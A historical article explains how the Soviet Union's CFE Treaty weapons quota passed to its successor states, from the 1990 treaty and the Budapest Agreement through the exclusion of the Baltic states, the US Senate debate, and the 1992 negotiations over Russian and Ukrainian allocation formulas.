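# How the Soviet Union's CFE weapons quota was divided among its successor states: the Tashkent Agreement of 1992

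## The CFE Treaty and the Soviet Union's quota in 1990

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, set a quota for the Soviet Union's tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe. The Soviet Union dissolved thirteen months later, leaving the weapons under that quota in several new states, none of which had signed the treaty. On 15 May 1992, eight of these states met in Tashkent and divided the quota among themselves.

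NATO's sixteen members signed the treaty in 1990 with the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance: the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. They had been negotiating in Vienna since March 1989, chiefly about the Soviet Union's numerical lead in conventional forces. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), which recommended the treaty to the full US Senate, attributes part of the nuclear arms race to that lead, because every NATO strategy had relied on nuclear weapons to offset it.

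The CFE Treaty set an equal ceiling for East and West on five kinds of weapon, known together as treaty-limited equipment. The ceiling applied only within the treaty's "area of application", the parties' land territory from the Atlantic to the Urals. In the Soviet Union, this area covered everything west of the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. It included a western strip of Kazakhstan but not the four republics to its south. Tashkent, where eight successor states divided the area's weapons in 1992, was therefore outside it.

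### Limits for each group

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition, 1993) sets its ceilings for two "groups of States Parties", whose members it lists by name, rather than for NATO and the Warsaw Pact. A later part of the Senate report, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online as *Inspections and Verification*, explains the wording as a concession to France, which disliked any bargain between blocs. Nobody had planned it, but because the eastern group consists of states that signed the Treaty of Warsaw in 1955, it outlived the Warsaw Pact, which its members abolished in July 1991.

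Each group may hold the following:

| | Limit per group | Of which in active units | Flank zone, active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 4,700 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 5,900 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 6,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | no separate limit |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | no separate limit |

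Article IV of the treaty sets the limit for armoured combat vehicles at 30,000, though the figure sometimes appears as 36,000, for instance in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022).

The second column reflects a worry about surprise attack. Tanks in a depot take longer to deploy than tanks with a regiment, so the treaty lets each group keep more equipment than it may have with its troops, provided that the surplus is in "designated permanent storage sites". Each site must have a continuous fence with no more than three gates. Apart from small numbers under repair, a state must give 42 days' notice before it removes any equipment, and must generally return it within 42 days. The treaty does not define an active unit, but equipment counts as active if it is not in a designated site, as the State Department's analysis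 in the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991) points out.

The flank zone covers the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. It includes Norway, Iceland, Greece and the part of Turkey within the treaty area on the western side, and Bulgaria, Romania and the Soviet military districts of Leningrad, Odessa, North Caucasus and Transcaucasus on the eastern side. Each group of states may hold 20,000 tanks, of which up to 15,300 may be in the rest of the treaty area, leaving 4,700 for the flanks. The flank limits for armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces, calculated the same way, are 5,900 and 6,000. Soviet forces were then leaving central Europe, and the governments on the flanks feared that Moscow would station them near their borders instead. The treaty also sets nested limits within the rest of the area, which become stricter towards the old front line in Germany.

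All these zones followed the boundaries of Soviet military districts rather than the borders of the republics, which made sense while one general staff ran the districts. The Odessa district, for example, included both southern Ukraine and Moldova. The successor states would therefore have to divide the flank limits as well as the overall quota.

### From group limit to national quota

Only a state can destroy tanks or be held responsible for having too many, so the treaty also divides each group's limit into national quotas, which it calls "maximum levels for holdings". Article VII requires each state to agree its quota with the other members of its group and to notify all the other parties to the treaty. Each state is then responsible only for its own quota.

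Under Article VI, neither group may allot a single state more than roughly a third of what both groups together may hold. In practice this "sufficiency rule" affected only the Soviet Union. The limit for tanks is 13,300, about a third of the combined 40,000. For aircraft it is 5,150 out of 13,600, or nearly 38 per cent. The two sides had long disputed these limits. NATO had proposed 30 per cent, while the Soviet Union asked for 35 to 40, and later for at least 40, arguing that it now had to balance the whole of NATO alone. In September 1990 its own allies sided with NATO. Their group's total was fixed, so every additional Soviet tank would have come out of the share of Poland, Hungary or one of the others.

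The six eastern states settled their shares in Budapest on 3 November 1990, two weeks before the CFE Treaty was signed in Paris. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Agreement on Maximum Levels for Holdings of Conventional Arms and Equipment* (1990) gives the Soviet Union 13,150 tanks, 20,000 armoured combat vehicles, 13,175 artillery pieces, 5,150 combat aircraft and 1,500 attack helicopters. The tank and artillery figures are slightly lower than Article VI of the treaty would have allowed. A note to the agreement assigns 2,650 tanks, 2,080 armoured combat vehicles and 2,350 artillery pieces to storage, leaving 10,500, 17,920 and 10,825 respectively for active units.

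The six eastern states' quotas added up to exactly the group's limit for each of the five kinds of weapon. The group had no reserve in any category, so a state that wanted a larger quota had to get it from another member. NATO's members claimed only 19,142 of their 20,000 tanks, *Verification of the CFE Treaty* reports (Koulik and Kokoski, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1991).

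Article II of the Budapest Agreement sets out how a state can raise its quota. The state notifies the other five, and interested parties then have 14 days to tell all the others their position. If they do not agree, the state seeking the increase must call consultations within 21 days of receiving their answers. It may go ahead only if all other interested parties consent and the increase complies with the CFE Treaty. The treaty requires 90 days' notice to all its parties and, if the increase would break a group limit, a matching cut in another state's quota. The Budapest Agreement does not define an "interested" party. The need for consent was not unique to the eastern states. On the day of signature, Archie Hamilton, a British defence minister, described the same condition in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard 1990).

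The Senate report described these national quotas more favorably, saying that they spared the East European governments from having to deal with Moscow over the ceilings. That was true for states satisfied with their quotas, but any East European state that wanted a larger one still needed Soviet consent, just as the Soviet Union needed their consent to raise its own.

### Quota, holdings and reduction liability

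A state's quota is the number of weapons it may have. Its holdings are the number it has in the treaty area on a given date, and its reduction liability is the number it must destroy or convert to bring its holdings down to its quota.

A hypothetical state with a quota of 100 tanks and holdings of 130 at signature has a reduction liability of 30. It must dispose of those 30 tanks within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force, under foreign inspection. Moving them east of the Urals after signature would not reduce the liability, because the treaty counts holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever are greater. If the state later cuts its army to 90 tanks, its quota remains 100 and no neighbour may claim the unused ten.

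Suppose this state breaks in two, with 70 of the 130 tanks on one side of the new border and 60 on the other. The two new states must still divide the quota, and their split determines how many tanks each has to destroy. If the first gets a quota of 60 and the second 40, they must destroy 10 and 20 tanks respectively. If the first gets 40 and the second 60, the first must destroy 30 and the second none.

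The real Soviet figures were these:

| | Quota | Holdings declared in November 1990 | Holdings as corrected in February 1991 | Corrected holdings above quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 13,150 | 20,694 | 20,725 | 7,575 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 20,000 | 29,348 | 29,890 | 9,890 |
| Artillery pieces | 13,175 | 13,828 | 13,938 | 763 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,150 | 6,445 | 6,611 | 1,461 |
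| Attack helicopters | 1,500 | 1,330 | 1,481 | none |

The November figures come from a history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, and the February figures come from Koulik and Kokoski. The Soviet Union declared both sets. The treaty gave every party 90 days to correct its data, so published figures for Soviet holdings in 1990 often differ only because they were declared on different dates. The corrected figures put the Soviet Union 19,689 weapons over its quota, about half of them armoured combat vehicles.

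Western governments questioned the declaration. US officials reported to President George Bush that it fell short of earlier Soviet data by 20,000 to 40,000 items. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had moved the equipment or scrapped it. They said it had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and sent another 8,000 to units in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee accepted that the army had moved huge quantities of equipment east before the treaty was signed, partly to avoid having to destroy it, but did not think this weakened the treaty much. The transfers did leave fewer weapons to destroy. Administration officials had once told the committee to expect the destruction of some 100,000 Soviet weapons. By November 1991 the committee put the figure at about 23,000, including the equipment of naval infantry and coastal defence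 units, which Moscow had at first tried to keep outside the treaty's limits.

### A signed treaty that was not in force

Under Article XXII, the treaty would enter into force ten days after all 22 states named in its preamble, including the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, had deposited their ratifications with the Dutch government. If one of them did not ratify, the treaty could not take effect for any.

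The disputes over Soviet data and naval units held up ratification by national parliaments until an extraordinary conference settled them on 14 June 1991. When hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup on 19 August, only Czechoslovakia had deposited its ratification. Twelve states had done so by the end of December, but the Soviet Union never did.

In the meantime only parts of the treaty applied. Under a protocol on provisional application, the parties had to notify their quotas and exchange data from the day of signature. They could also meet in the Joint Consultative Group, the body in Vienna that settles questions of interpretation, and call an extraordinary conference, as France had done in June. The protocol left out the group limits, the flank limits, the one-third rule and the duty to stay within one's quota. These would in any case have taken effect only 40 months after entry into force.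 The protocol was also due to lapse after twelve months unless all parties agreed to extend it. They evidently did, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992) reports that they met under the same clause the following July, when they finally agreed to apply the whole treaty provisionally.

The Budapest Agreement was in practice no firmer than NATO's loose agreement in principle about its own shares. The Budapest Agreement was formally a legally binding treaty, as Koulik and Kokoski note, but it was to take effect only together with the CFE Treaty. Until then, only its provisions on notifying the quotas applied, so the rule that no state could raise its quota without the others' consent was not yet in force when the Soviet Union dissolved.

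Even if they had been in force, neither the CFE Treaty nor the Budapest rule would have settled how to divide the Soviet quota. The treaty has articles on amendment and withdrawal, and it provides for a state that changes groups, but none of its 23 articles deals with the breakup of a party. The Budapest rule covers existing parties that want a larger quota, so it would not have applied to new states that had none.

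Observers noticed the gap in the autumn of 1991, and most expected the republics to cooperate. In his preface to Koulik and Kokoski's report, dated October, Adam Daniel Rotfeld expected any new states to join the treaty "without amendments or reservations". The Senate committee was optimistic about Russia, Ukraine and Belorussia (now Belarus), and added that the United States risked almost nothing if they refused, because the treaty did not require it to destroy any weapons. The committee's report left open whether the republics would subdivide the Soviet quota. Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, was reportedly more concerned and wanted assurances from individual republics, above all Ukraine, that they would take on a proportionate share of the Soviet obligations. No text specified whether that share should be based on population, territory, or the weapons already in each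 republic.

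## Autumn 1991: the Baltic states are left out

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Soviet Union a few months before it dissolved. Moscow recognised their independence in September 1991, but Soviet units remained at their bases there with weapons covered by the CFE Treaty. The parties to the treaty had to settle who would be responsible for those weapons and whether the three states should receive a share of the Soviet quota.

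### Why the three states refused to join

None of the three Baltic states wanted to join the treaty. They regarded the Soviet troops as armies of occupation and feared that joining would legitimize the troops' presence, according to the history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty's terms gave some grounds for this fear, because a party with another party's forces on its territory is a "host" state with duties during inspections. Governments demanding a complete Soviet withdrawal had good reason to avoid that role.

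Membership might also have helped the Baltic states. The treaty forbids a party to station forces on another party's territory without its consent, and they could have cited that rule against the Soviet garrisons. Their refusal was not quite final. Baltic officials told a visiting US delegation that they were "not now inclined" to join but had not fully considered the question. In December, a British minister told Parliament that British officials had discussed the treaty in Estonia in mid-October and that British ambassadors had raised it with the Latvian and Lithuanian governments (Hansard 1991).

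The Baltic states could have joined the treaty with few changes to its text. In written answers to the Senate, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the State Department listed the changes: three more names in the preamble and in two articles, a new scale for sharing the costs of the Joint Consultative Group, and little else. The three states would have entered the eastern group, and any quota they claimed would have had to come from another member of that group, "presumably" the Soviet Union.

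The Baltic governments wanted the treaty to limit the Soviet weapons on their territory, but their refusal to join made this difficult. The treaty's area of application covers only its parties' own land, so once the Baltic territories were no longer Soviet, a Soviet tank in Latvia was outside the area and the treaty's limits did not apply to it. Moscow could have claimed that such tanks no longer counted and that it had fewer weapons to destroy. The three governments wanted the equipment to keep counting against the Soviet ceilings and, if possible, wanted the Soviet Union to destroy it under the treaty's rules.

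### The statement of 18 October 1991

US diplomats in Moscow sensed that the Soviet Foreign Ministry was open to a solution. They informally suggested an agreed statement, the method that had ended the dispute over naval infantry in June. When the Joint Consultative Group met in Vienna on 18 October, its chairman read out the statements and the delegates accepted them without comment. The Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (1991), includes the full text.

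The first point concerns territory. Because the three Baltic states are sovereign, the parties accept that their land lies outside the area of application.

The Soviet Union then undertakes to treat all its equipment "present, on or after 19 November, 1990" on the three territories as subject to the whole treaty. It must declare any treaty-limited equipment there as part of its holdings and count it towards its reduction liability. The undertaking is legally binding and lasts as long as the treaty does.

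The date matters because the treaty was signed on 19 November 1990. As worded, the undertaking covers any tank that Moscow had moved from Estonia to a depot beyond the Urals in spring 1991, as well as any that arrives in the Baltic states in 1992. Had it covered only what was in the Baltic states in October 1991, Moscow could have left out the tanks it had already moved.

The other 21 parties then made matching declarations that the Soviet equipment "shall be treated as subject to all provisions of the Treaty" (official text, published by the Dutch government on Overheid.nl). This turned a Soviet promise into an agreement among all 22 parties, and the chairman's text describes it as one.

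Inspection was harder to arrange, because the 22 could not bind three states that had not signed the treaty. The statement therefore acknowledged that inspectors would need the "consent and cooperation" of the Baltic governments. James Woolsey, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the parties would need invitations but that he expected no difficulty getting them. Baltic leaders had already signalled that they were willing. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would carry out the duties of an inspected state as far as the Baltic governments' arrangements allowed.

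The last point is that the agreement "will not be considered a precedent". The text gives no reason, but a plausible one is that the treaty area would keep shrinking if every republic that left the Soviet Union withdrew its land, and Ukraine alone would have removed a large part of it. Washington also saw the Baltic states as a special case. It had long wanted their independence and spoke of its "reestablishment".

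US officials nevertheless soon treated the agreement as a model. On 13 November Admiral David Jeremiah, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we already have a precedent" for counting Moscow's weapons in a republic outside the treaty. He suggested similar arrangements for any other small republic that seceded. The clause prevented a republic from claiming the Baltic treatment as a right, but it left the parties free to agree to the same terms again.

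### A smaller area and an undiminished quota

The statement reduced the treaty area but not the Soviet quota. The quota belonged to the Soviet Union as a state, and nothing in the treaty tied it to the size of its territory.

The hypothetical state described earlier has a quota of 100 tanks and holds 130. If ten of the 130 were in a province that became independent and stayed outside the treaty, and those ten no longer counted, the state would have to destroy 20 tanks instead of 30 and could keep the ten where they were. Under a rule like the one of 18 October, the ten would still count, and the state would have to destroy 30. Its quota would remain 100 either way, although it would have less land on which to keep those tanks.

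The Tashkent figures confirm that the Soviet quota was not reduced. When eight other successor states divided it seven months later, their shares in all five categories added up to exactly the totals the Soviet Union had received at Budapest in 1990. The split between active units and storage was also the same.

The Baltic states thus took no share of the quota, so the other successor states could divide all of it. The other states probably gained little from this. If each Baltic state had received 210 tanks, as Moldova did at Tashkent, the three together would have taken 630, or just under 5 per cent of the 13,150 in the quota.

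Part of the former Baltic military district, holding a considerable amount of equipment, stayed inside the treaty area because it belonged to Russia. The State Department said that Soviet weapons in the three Baltic states would also count against the regional limit for the zone that had included the district, so Moscow could not use them to get around that limit. It added that the troops might all leave before the limits took effect. Russia later took over the Soviet Union's obligations for those that remained.

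By the end of the year, Western governments treated the exclusion of the Baltic states as settled. On 12 December, four days after Russia, Ukraine and Belarus announced their new commonwealth, the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the treaty should apply throughout the area covered by the Soviet obligations, "except the Baltic states" (Hansard (1991)).

### The Senate asks about Ukraine

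Sam Nunn and John Warner, the chairman and the senior Republican of the Senate Armed Services Committee, were already considering what would happen if larger republics left the Soviet Union. On 8 October, ten days before the Vienna statement, they sent Secretary of State James Baker a list of questions, including how the treaty would apply to Ukraine or Byelorussia (Belarus) as separate states and what would become of the obligations of the rest of the Soviet Union. They also suggested that the Senate could insist that the treaty would become void if Ukraine gained full independence, unless Ukraine joined it and agreed that its weapons would count against the Soviet allotment.

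The State Department replied on 22 October that Ukraine and Byelorussia would "almost certainly" have to join the treaty if they kept significant amounts of equipment and no successor to the Soviet Union bound them to it. It saw no reason to insist that Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova join unless they held enough weapons to make other parties uneasy. It added that the parties could count any of Moscow's forces in those four republics, as they had in the Baltic states. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that the small republics' holdings were unlikely to be militarily significant.

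This was a judgement about threats to NATO. The Senate intelligence committee noted in November that violations too small to endanger the alliance could still matter to a small neighbouring state with few weapons of its own. The Caucasus fitted that description fairly well. Armenia and Azerbaijan were fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, and both complained the following spring that their proposed tank quotas were too low.

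Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, testified on 4 November that the Soviet break-up would very probably require only "technical fixes", and that existing treaty provisions would cover a reallocation of the Soviet quota. The regional limits could also stay as they were, because Moscow had deposited a map of its military districts when it signed the treaty. Those boundaries would hold for the treaty's purposes even if a new state had territory in two zones. The administration did not say how much of the quota each state would receive.

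This left open how many tanks Ukraine should have and what would happen if Moscow would not give them up. Ukraine was talking about an army of 450,000, and Nunn asked the witnesses whether anyone could be sure that Ukraine and the remaining union would agree to count Ukraine's weapons against the Soviet allotment. Two weeks later, his committee still listed as unsettled which state or states would "yield entitlements" to Ukraine.

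There were some grounds for optimism. On 30 October Russia and Ukraine had declared in Kiev that they were ready to observe the treaty, especially the parts about forces on their own territories. Robert Gates, the director of the CIA, expected the major republics to conclude that they were better off inside it. But Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had told his parliament that Russia would form its own army if the other republics went ahead with theirs, and the Kiev declaration did not cover how the armies would share the equipment.

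Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary of defense for policy, made a better argument for going ahead with the treaty. If Russia or Ukraine became independent, he said on 13 November, the treaty would provide "a ceiling under which the redivision of forces could take place". The republics might quarrel about their shares, but they would be dividing a fixed total instead of each setting its own limit. This depended on the republics accepting the old Soviet total, which the administration expected but could not guarantee.

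### Changed circumstances

Nunn and Warner had also asked when the creation of new states would entitle the United States to leave the treaty under the doctrine of "changed circumstances" (*rebus sic stantibus*). This rule of customary international law lets a party end or leave a treaty when the situation on which the treaty was based has fundamentally changed.

The State Department set demanding tests for applying the doctrine. The change must have been unforeseen when the parties concluded the treaty, and it must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. The United States had applied the doctrine only once, during the Second World War, when President Franklin Roosevelt suspended the Load Lines Convention, which limits how heavily merchant ships may be loaded.

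A secession would not meet these tests by itself. If the new state remained bound by the obligations for its territory, there would be no case for invoking the doctrine. A case could arise only if a militarily significant new state refused to accept the treaty. Even then, the department thought the doctrine unnecessary, because the treaty has its own provisions for consultation, amendment and withdrawal. Woolsey went a little further in his testimony, saying he thought a country of Ukraine's size with substantial forces could amount to a fundamental change.

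The test about obligations would have been awkward for the United States because it had so few, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had stressed. A Ukrainian refusal would have upset the military balance the treaty was meant to create but would hardly have changed what the United States had to do.

The administration also resisted a condition that would void the treaty if Ukraine stayed out. Such a condition would have needed the explicit agreement of the other 21 parties, three of which had already ratified, and could have reopened the whole negotiation. It might also have proved the wrong response to circumstances nobody could yet foresee.

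On 18 November the Armed Services Committee recommended a gentler condition. If Ukraine, Belorussia or Russia became independent and stayed outside the treaty, the president would have to consult the Senate at once about withdrawal. If he decided against withdrawing, he would ask for an extraordinary conference of the parties, with the new state invited. If that state still refused to join, he would send the Senate any amendments the conference had agreed or, if there were none, recommend whether to stay in the treaty. Eight Republicans on the committee, including Warner, suggested going as far as requiring withdrawal unless the president resubmitted the treaty or sent amendments to deal with the change. Three of the eight thought it was too early to act before the coming independence referendums in Ukraine and Belorussia.

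The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty the next day by 19 votes to 0. It attached five conditions and four declarations, including one condition on the Baltic states and another on the disputed Soviet data. On 25 November, six days before Ukraine's referendum, the full Senate gave its consent by 90 votes to 4, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 273* (1991). The Senate's conditions bound only the US executive, so even the strictest proposal could have taken the United States out of the treaty but could not have brought Ukraine in or set its share of the Soviet quota.

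### Russia's later complaint

A state without a quota also has no upper limit on its weapons. This caused little concern in 1991, when the Baltic states had hardly any heavy weapons, but in 2004 all three joined NATO. Russia then complained that neither the original treaty nor the 1999 adapted version covered them, and it tried to change this at the treaty's review conference in 2006. The Jamestown Foundation's *NATO and GUAM Countries Hold Firm at CFE Treaty Review Conference* explains that Russia's draft decision called for the adapted treaty to enter into force in 2007 and for talks on the "accession of new participants", meaning the Baltic states.

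Moscow also argued that NATO's enlargement could take the alliance over its limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this argument false because the limits applied to the treaty's western group of states, not to NATO. The newer NATO members never belonged to that group.

That answer is sound on enlargement, but it does not resolve the complaint about the Baltic states. The October 1991 agreement covered only Soviet equipment on their territory. If another NATO member moved a tank to Estonia, the tank would be outside the area of application and would not count against any quota. Russia was therefore right that the treaty had a gap. But Moscow had agreed to take the three states' territory out of the treaty area, and they had stayed out largely because Moscow's troops were still there. The accession that Russia proposed in 2006 depended on the adapted treaty, which never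 entered into force.

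## December 1991 to May 1992: who inherits the treaty, and in what shares

By December 1991 all the newly independent republics had said they would honour the arms treaties Mikhail Gorbachev had signed. US officials doubted that these promises settled much, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fears Arms Race Among Soviet States*. One pointed out that the CFE Treaty "didn't break up the totals among those states", so each might want a share its neighbours thought excessive. Secretary of State James Baker warned of "internal arms races" and said that some republics, notably Azerbaijan, were already arming for war against others.

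Before leaving to tour the region, Baker called on "relevant authorities" in the former union to carry out the treaty. He did not specify which republics would be parties to it, and the republics had to settle that before they could divide the Soviet quota.

### One heir or eight

When a state breaks up, one of the resulting states may count as the old state with less territory. This "continuing state" is the same legal person as before, so it keeps its treaties. A "successor state" is a new legal person that takes over treaty rights and duties for the territory it governs.

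The distinction affected the bargaining over weapons. If Russia was the continuing state, it already held the whole Soviet quota. The other republics would have to ask it for a share, and if the talks failed, Russia would keep everything. If all the republics were successors, none of them, including Russia, had a quota until they agreed on a division.

The North Atlantic Cooperation Council, a new forum for NATO and its former adversaries, convened a High Level Working Group at NATO headquarters on 10 January 1992 to discuss the treaty's future. Every invited state except Kazakhstan attended. Vladimir Petrovskiy, representing Russia, said that only Russia needed to ratify the treaty and that it would then negotiate the "necessary adjustments" with the other republics. All the other states rejected this, according to the US On-Site Inspection Agency's history, archived by the Federation of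 American Scientists. They wanted each new state in the treaty area to be a successor and, once it had signed and ratified, an original party.

The history does not record Petrovskiy's reasons, but there was a reasonable case for his position. The treaty could not enter into force without Soviet ratification. If Russia took the Soviet Union's place, the list of parties could stay as it was and Russia's ratification would replace the Soviet one. There was also a precedent, since Russia had recently taken over the Soviet seat on the United Nations Security Council with Washington's support. Washington also backed it as heir to the Soviet nuclear forces, as the Chinese weekly *Beijing Review* noted in an article translated in the 29 June 1992 issue of *Arms Control*, a bulletin of JPRS, the US government's press-translation service.

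Conventional weapons were harder to treat this way. Only one state can occupy a Security Council seat, and Washington wanted the nuclear weapons to stay under one command, but each republic intended to control its own tanks and artillery. Russia's ratification of the treaty could not oblige Ukraine to destroy tanks or admit inspectors.

If Ukraine and Belarus had stayed outside the treaty, their territory would have left the treaty area, as the Baltic states' had in October. The parties could hardly have repeated the Baltic solution, because Ukraine did not accept that the equipment on its soil belonged to Moscow.

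Making every state a successor also had a drawback, because the treaty now needed eight ratifications from the former Soviet Union instead of one, and any of the eight states could delay it for everyone. Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan had still not completed theirs when the parties met in Helsinki on 9 July, according to another chapter of the history on the Federation of American Scientists site.

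### The principles of 10 January

After a long discussion, the delegates in Brussels agreed on a short list of principles:

- The treaty should enter into force without renegotiation, and the parties should carry it out in full as soon as possible.
- The new states together should account for all the Soviet Union's obligations and apportion them in a manner acceptable to all parties to the treaty.
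- Every new state in the area of application should ratify.
- Any updating of the text should wait until the treaty was in force.
- Entry into force should come as soon as possible, preferably by the time of the Helsinki review conference, which was to run from March to July 1992.

They also agreed that the working group should continue, and it met every month from February to May.

The ban on renegotiation kept the Soviet total fixed, so the republics had the ceiling that Paul Wolfowitz had counted on in November. It also preserved the flank limits, which would soon cause trouble. The second principle meant that no Soviet obligation could lapse just because no republic claimed it. It also gave the other parties a say in the division, so Poland or Turkey could object to a bargain that all eight states had accepted. But the principles set no basis for dividing the total among the republics.

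Russia eventually accepted the majority's view. All eight states signed the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992) in Tashkent, acting, in the words of its preamble, "as states successors of the USSR in regard to the Treaty". The phrase "in regard to the Treaty" limited Russia's concession, so Russia could be one successor among eight under the CFE Treaty and still be the continuing state at the United Nations.

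### Russia asks for two-thirds

Six days after the Brussels meeting, the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the loose association that had replaced the Soviet Union, met in Minsk. Russia proposed that it receive two-thirds of the Soviet ground weapons. Its treaty negotiator also declared that Russia would coordinate inspections, escorts for the inspectors and the destruction of weapons in all the CIS states.

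This would have regained some of what Russia had lost in Brussels. The other states could each have ratified the treaty, but Moscow would have run its daily operation on their territory. The arrangement would have helped Western inspectors in practice, because the republics still had to agree on how many of their bases foreigners could inspect and where to destroy the surplus. Ukraine and the other states refused.

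Two Ukrainian officers, Major General Vadim Grechaninov and Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Lartsev, described the bargaining in detail in the Kiev newspaper *Golos Ukrainy* on 23 June 1992. Grechaninov headed the strategic research centre of Ukraine's Main Staff. Their account appeared in English in the 11 September issue of JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992). It is partisan, and they blame Moscow's "selfishness" for most of the difficulties, but it contains figures that the US history lacks.

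The officers write that Russia asked for 8,800 tanks, which they give as 66.1 per cent of the quota. The Soviet quota was 13,150, so the correct figure is 66.9 per cent. They may have divided by 13,300 instead, the most that the treaty allowed any single state, which gives a percentage closer to theirs. Either way, Russia asked for about two-thirds. Neither account explains how it arrived at that number. According to the officers, the bid's main effect was to unite the other delegations against Moscow.

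### The end of the joint army

The founders of the CIS had meant to keep the former Soviet forces under common control. With a joint army, national quotas would have mattered less, and it would have been natural for a single office to handle inspections. But Ukraine was already building its own army, and at the Minsk summit on 14 February three republics refused to place their forces under joint command.

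The Minsk summit achieved little, though perhaps slightly more than journalists suggested. The leaders adopted at least one document, an agreement on a unified defence budget. A Moscow newspaper printed its text six days later, and Soviet News Abstracts' *CIS Agreement on Unified Defense Budget and Financing Procedure* (1992) summarises it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Military Stalemate Threatens Soviet Arms-Control Treaties*, published on 20 March, nevertheless reported that the leaders had adopted none of some 40 prepared documents. The budget agreement did not save the joint army. In March President Boris Yeltsin created a Russian defence ministry by decree, and General Geliy Batenin, the Russian foreign minister's senior military adviser, told the Monitor that "the sooner we divide this Army, the better it will be".

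Russian officials admitted to the newspaper that there was almost no consensus on how to divide it and thought the CFE Treaty was in particular doubt. The CIS leaders met in Kiev that day and again failed to settle their disputes. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, whom the US history mistakenly calls foreign minister, complained that the CIS had not resolved a single major military question.

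The detailed work on the quotas took place below summit level. On 30 January the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) admitted ten CIS states, which signed letters promising to ratify the CFE Treaty promptly and assume the Soviet obligations. The CIS states then set up a group of experts, mostly senior officers, to compare the structure of their forces with the treaty's ceilings and required reductions. The group looked for a formula that all the states could accept from February to April.

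### Territory, population and borders

After the others rejected its first bid, Russia proposed a rule it called the "generalised indicator", which averaged each state's shares of territory, population and border length. On a simple average, for example, a state with 60 per cent of the land, 40 per cent of the people and 50 per cent of the borders would get half of the weapons.

Grechaninov and Lartsev list the shares that this produced. The numbers of tanks below apply those percentages to the quota of 13,150.

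| | Share under Russia's rule | Tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 54.1% | 7,114 |
| Ukraine | 21.8% | 2,867 |
| Belarus | 6.6% | 868 |
| Azerbaijan | 4.3% | 565 |
| Georgia | 3.8% | 500 |
| Armenia | 2.8% | 368 |
| Moldova | 2.3% | 302 |

The shares add up to 95.7 per cent. The remaining 4.3 per cent was presumably for Kazakhstan, which took part in the talks but is missing from the list.

This was a real concession by Russia, whose share of the tanks would have fallen by almost 1,700 from its opening bid. The Ukrainian officers still objected, mainly to counting territory in the division. Much of Russia's land in the treaty area was tundra, Arctic islands and northern forest, where no commander would station a tank division. Russia would therefore gain weapons by counting Franz Josef Land but could only use them elsewhere, and the officers expected it to station them near the Baltic states,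 Belarus and Ukraine. Russian politicians were making claims to Crimea at the time, and Russia and Ukraine were also quarrelling over the Black Sea Fleet.

The officers' objection to counting empty land is fair, but their claim that the rule favoured only Russia is less convincing. The rule would have given Armenia 368 tanks and Azerbaijan 565, whereas each received 220 at Tashkent. Moldova and Georgia would also have done better under it. Ukraine and Belarus would clearly have lost, because they were fairly compact countries with large forces already on their soil.

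### Military need and weapons already in place

Ukraine proposed an "averaged criterion" that combined five indicators: each state's population, its need for weapons given how the strategic situation had changed since November 1990, a comparison of its needs with its population and its neighbours' arsenals, the treaty's regional limits, and the number of weapons that the state's own plan for its armed forces required.

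These indicators seem unlikely to have settled an argument. Both sides can look up figures for territory and population, but a state's military needs depend largely on whom it fears, and its own general staff decides what goes into its defence plan. Counting the national plan would have rewarded Ukraine for planning a large army. The officers do not say how much weight each indicator carried.

They also argued, more simply, that if the members of the CIS had any strategic interests in common, each should receive the same percentage of the quota as it had held of Soviet equipment when the treaty was signed in 1990. A republic with a quarter of the Soviet tanks would get a quarter of the tank quota, and every republic would cut its holdings by the same proportion. The officers put Ukraine's share at 27.9 per cent. They do not show the calculation, but they give the figure directly after this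 argument, so it probably reflects the equipment in Ukraine in 1990 more than the five indicators.

A 27.9 per cent share of the tank quota comes to about 3,670 tanks, some 800 more than Ukraine would have received under Russia's formula. Each side had chosen a basis that suited it, since Russia had the most land and Ukraine had inherited well-equipped districts that the Soviet army had prepared for a war with NATO.

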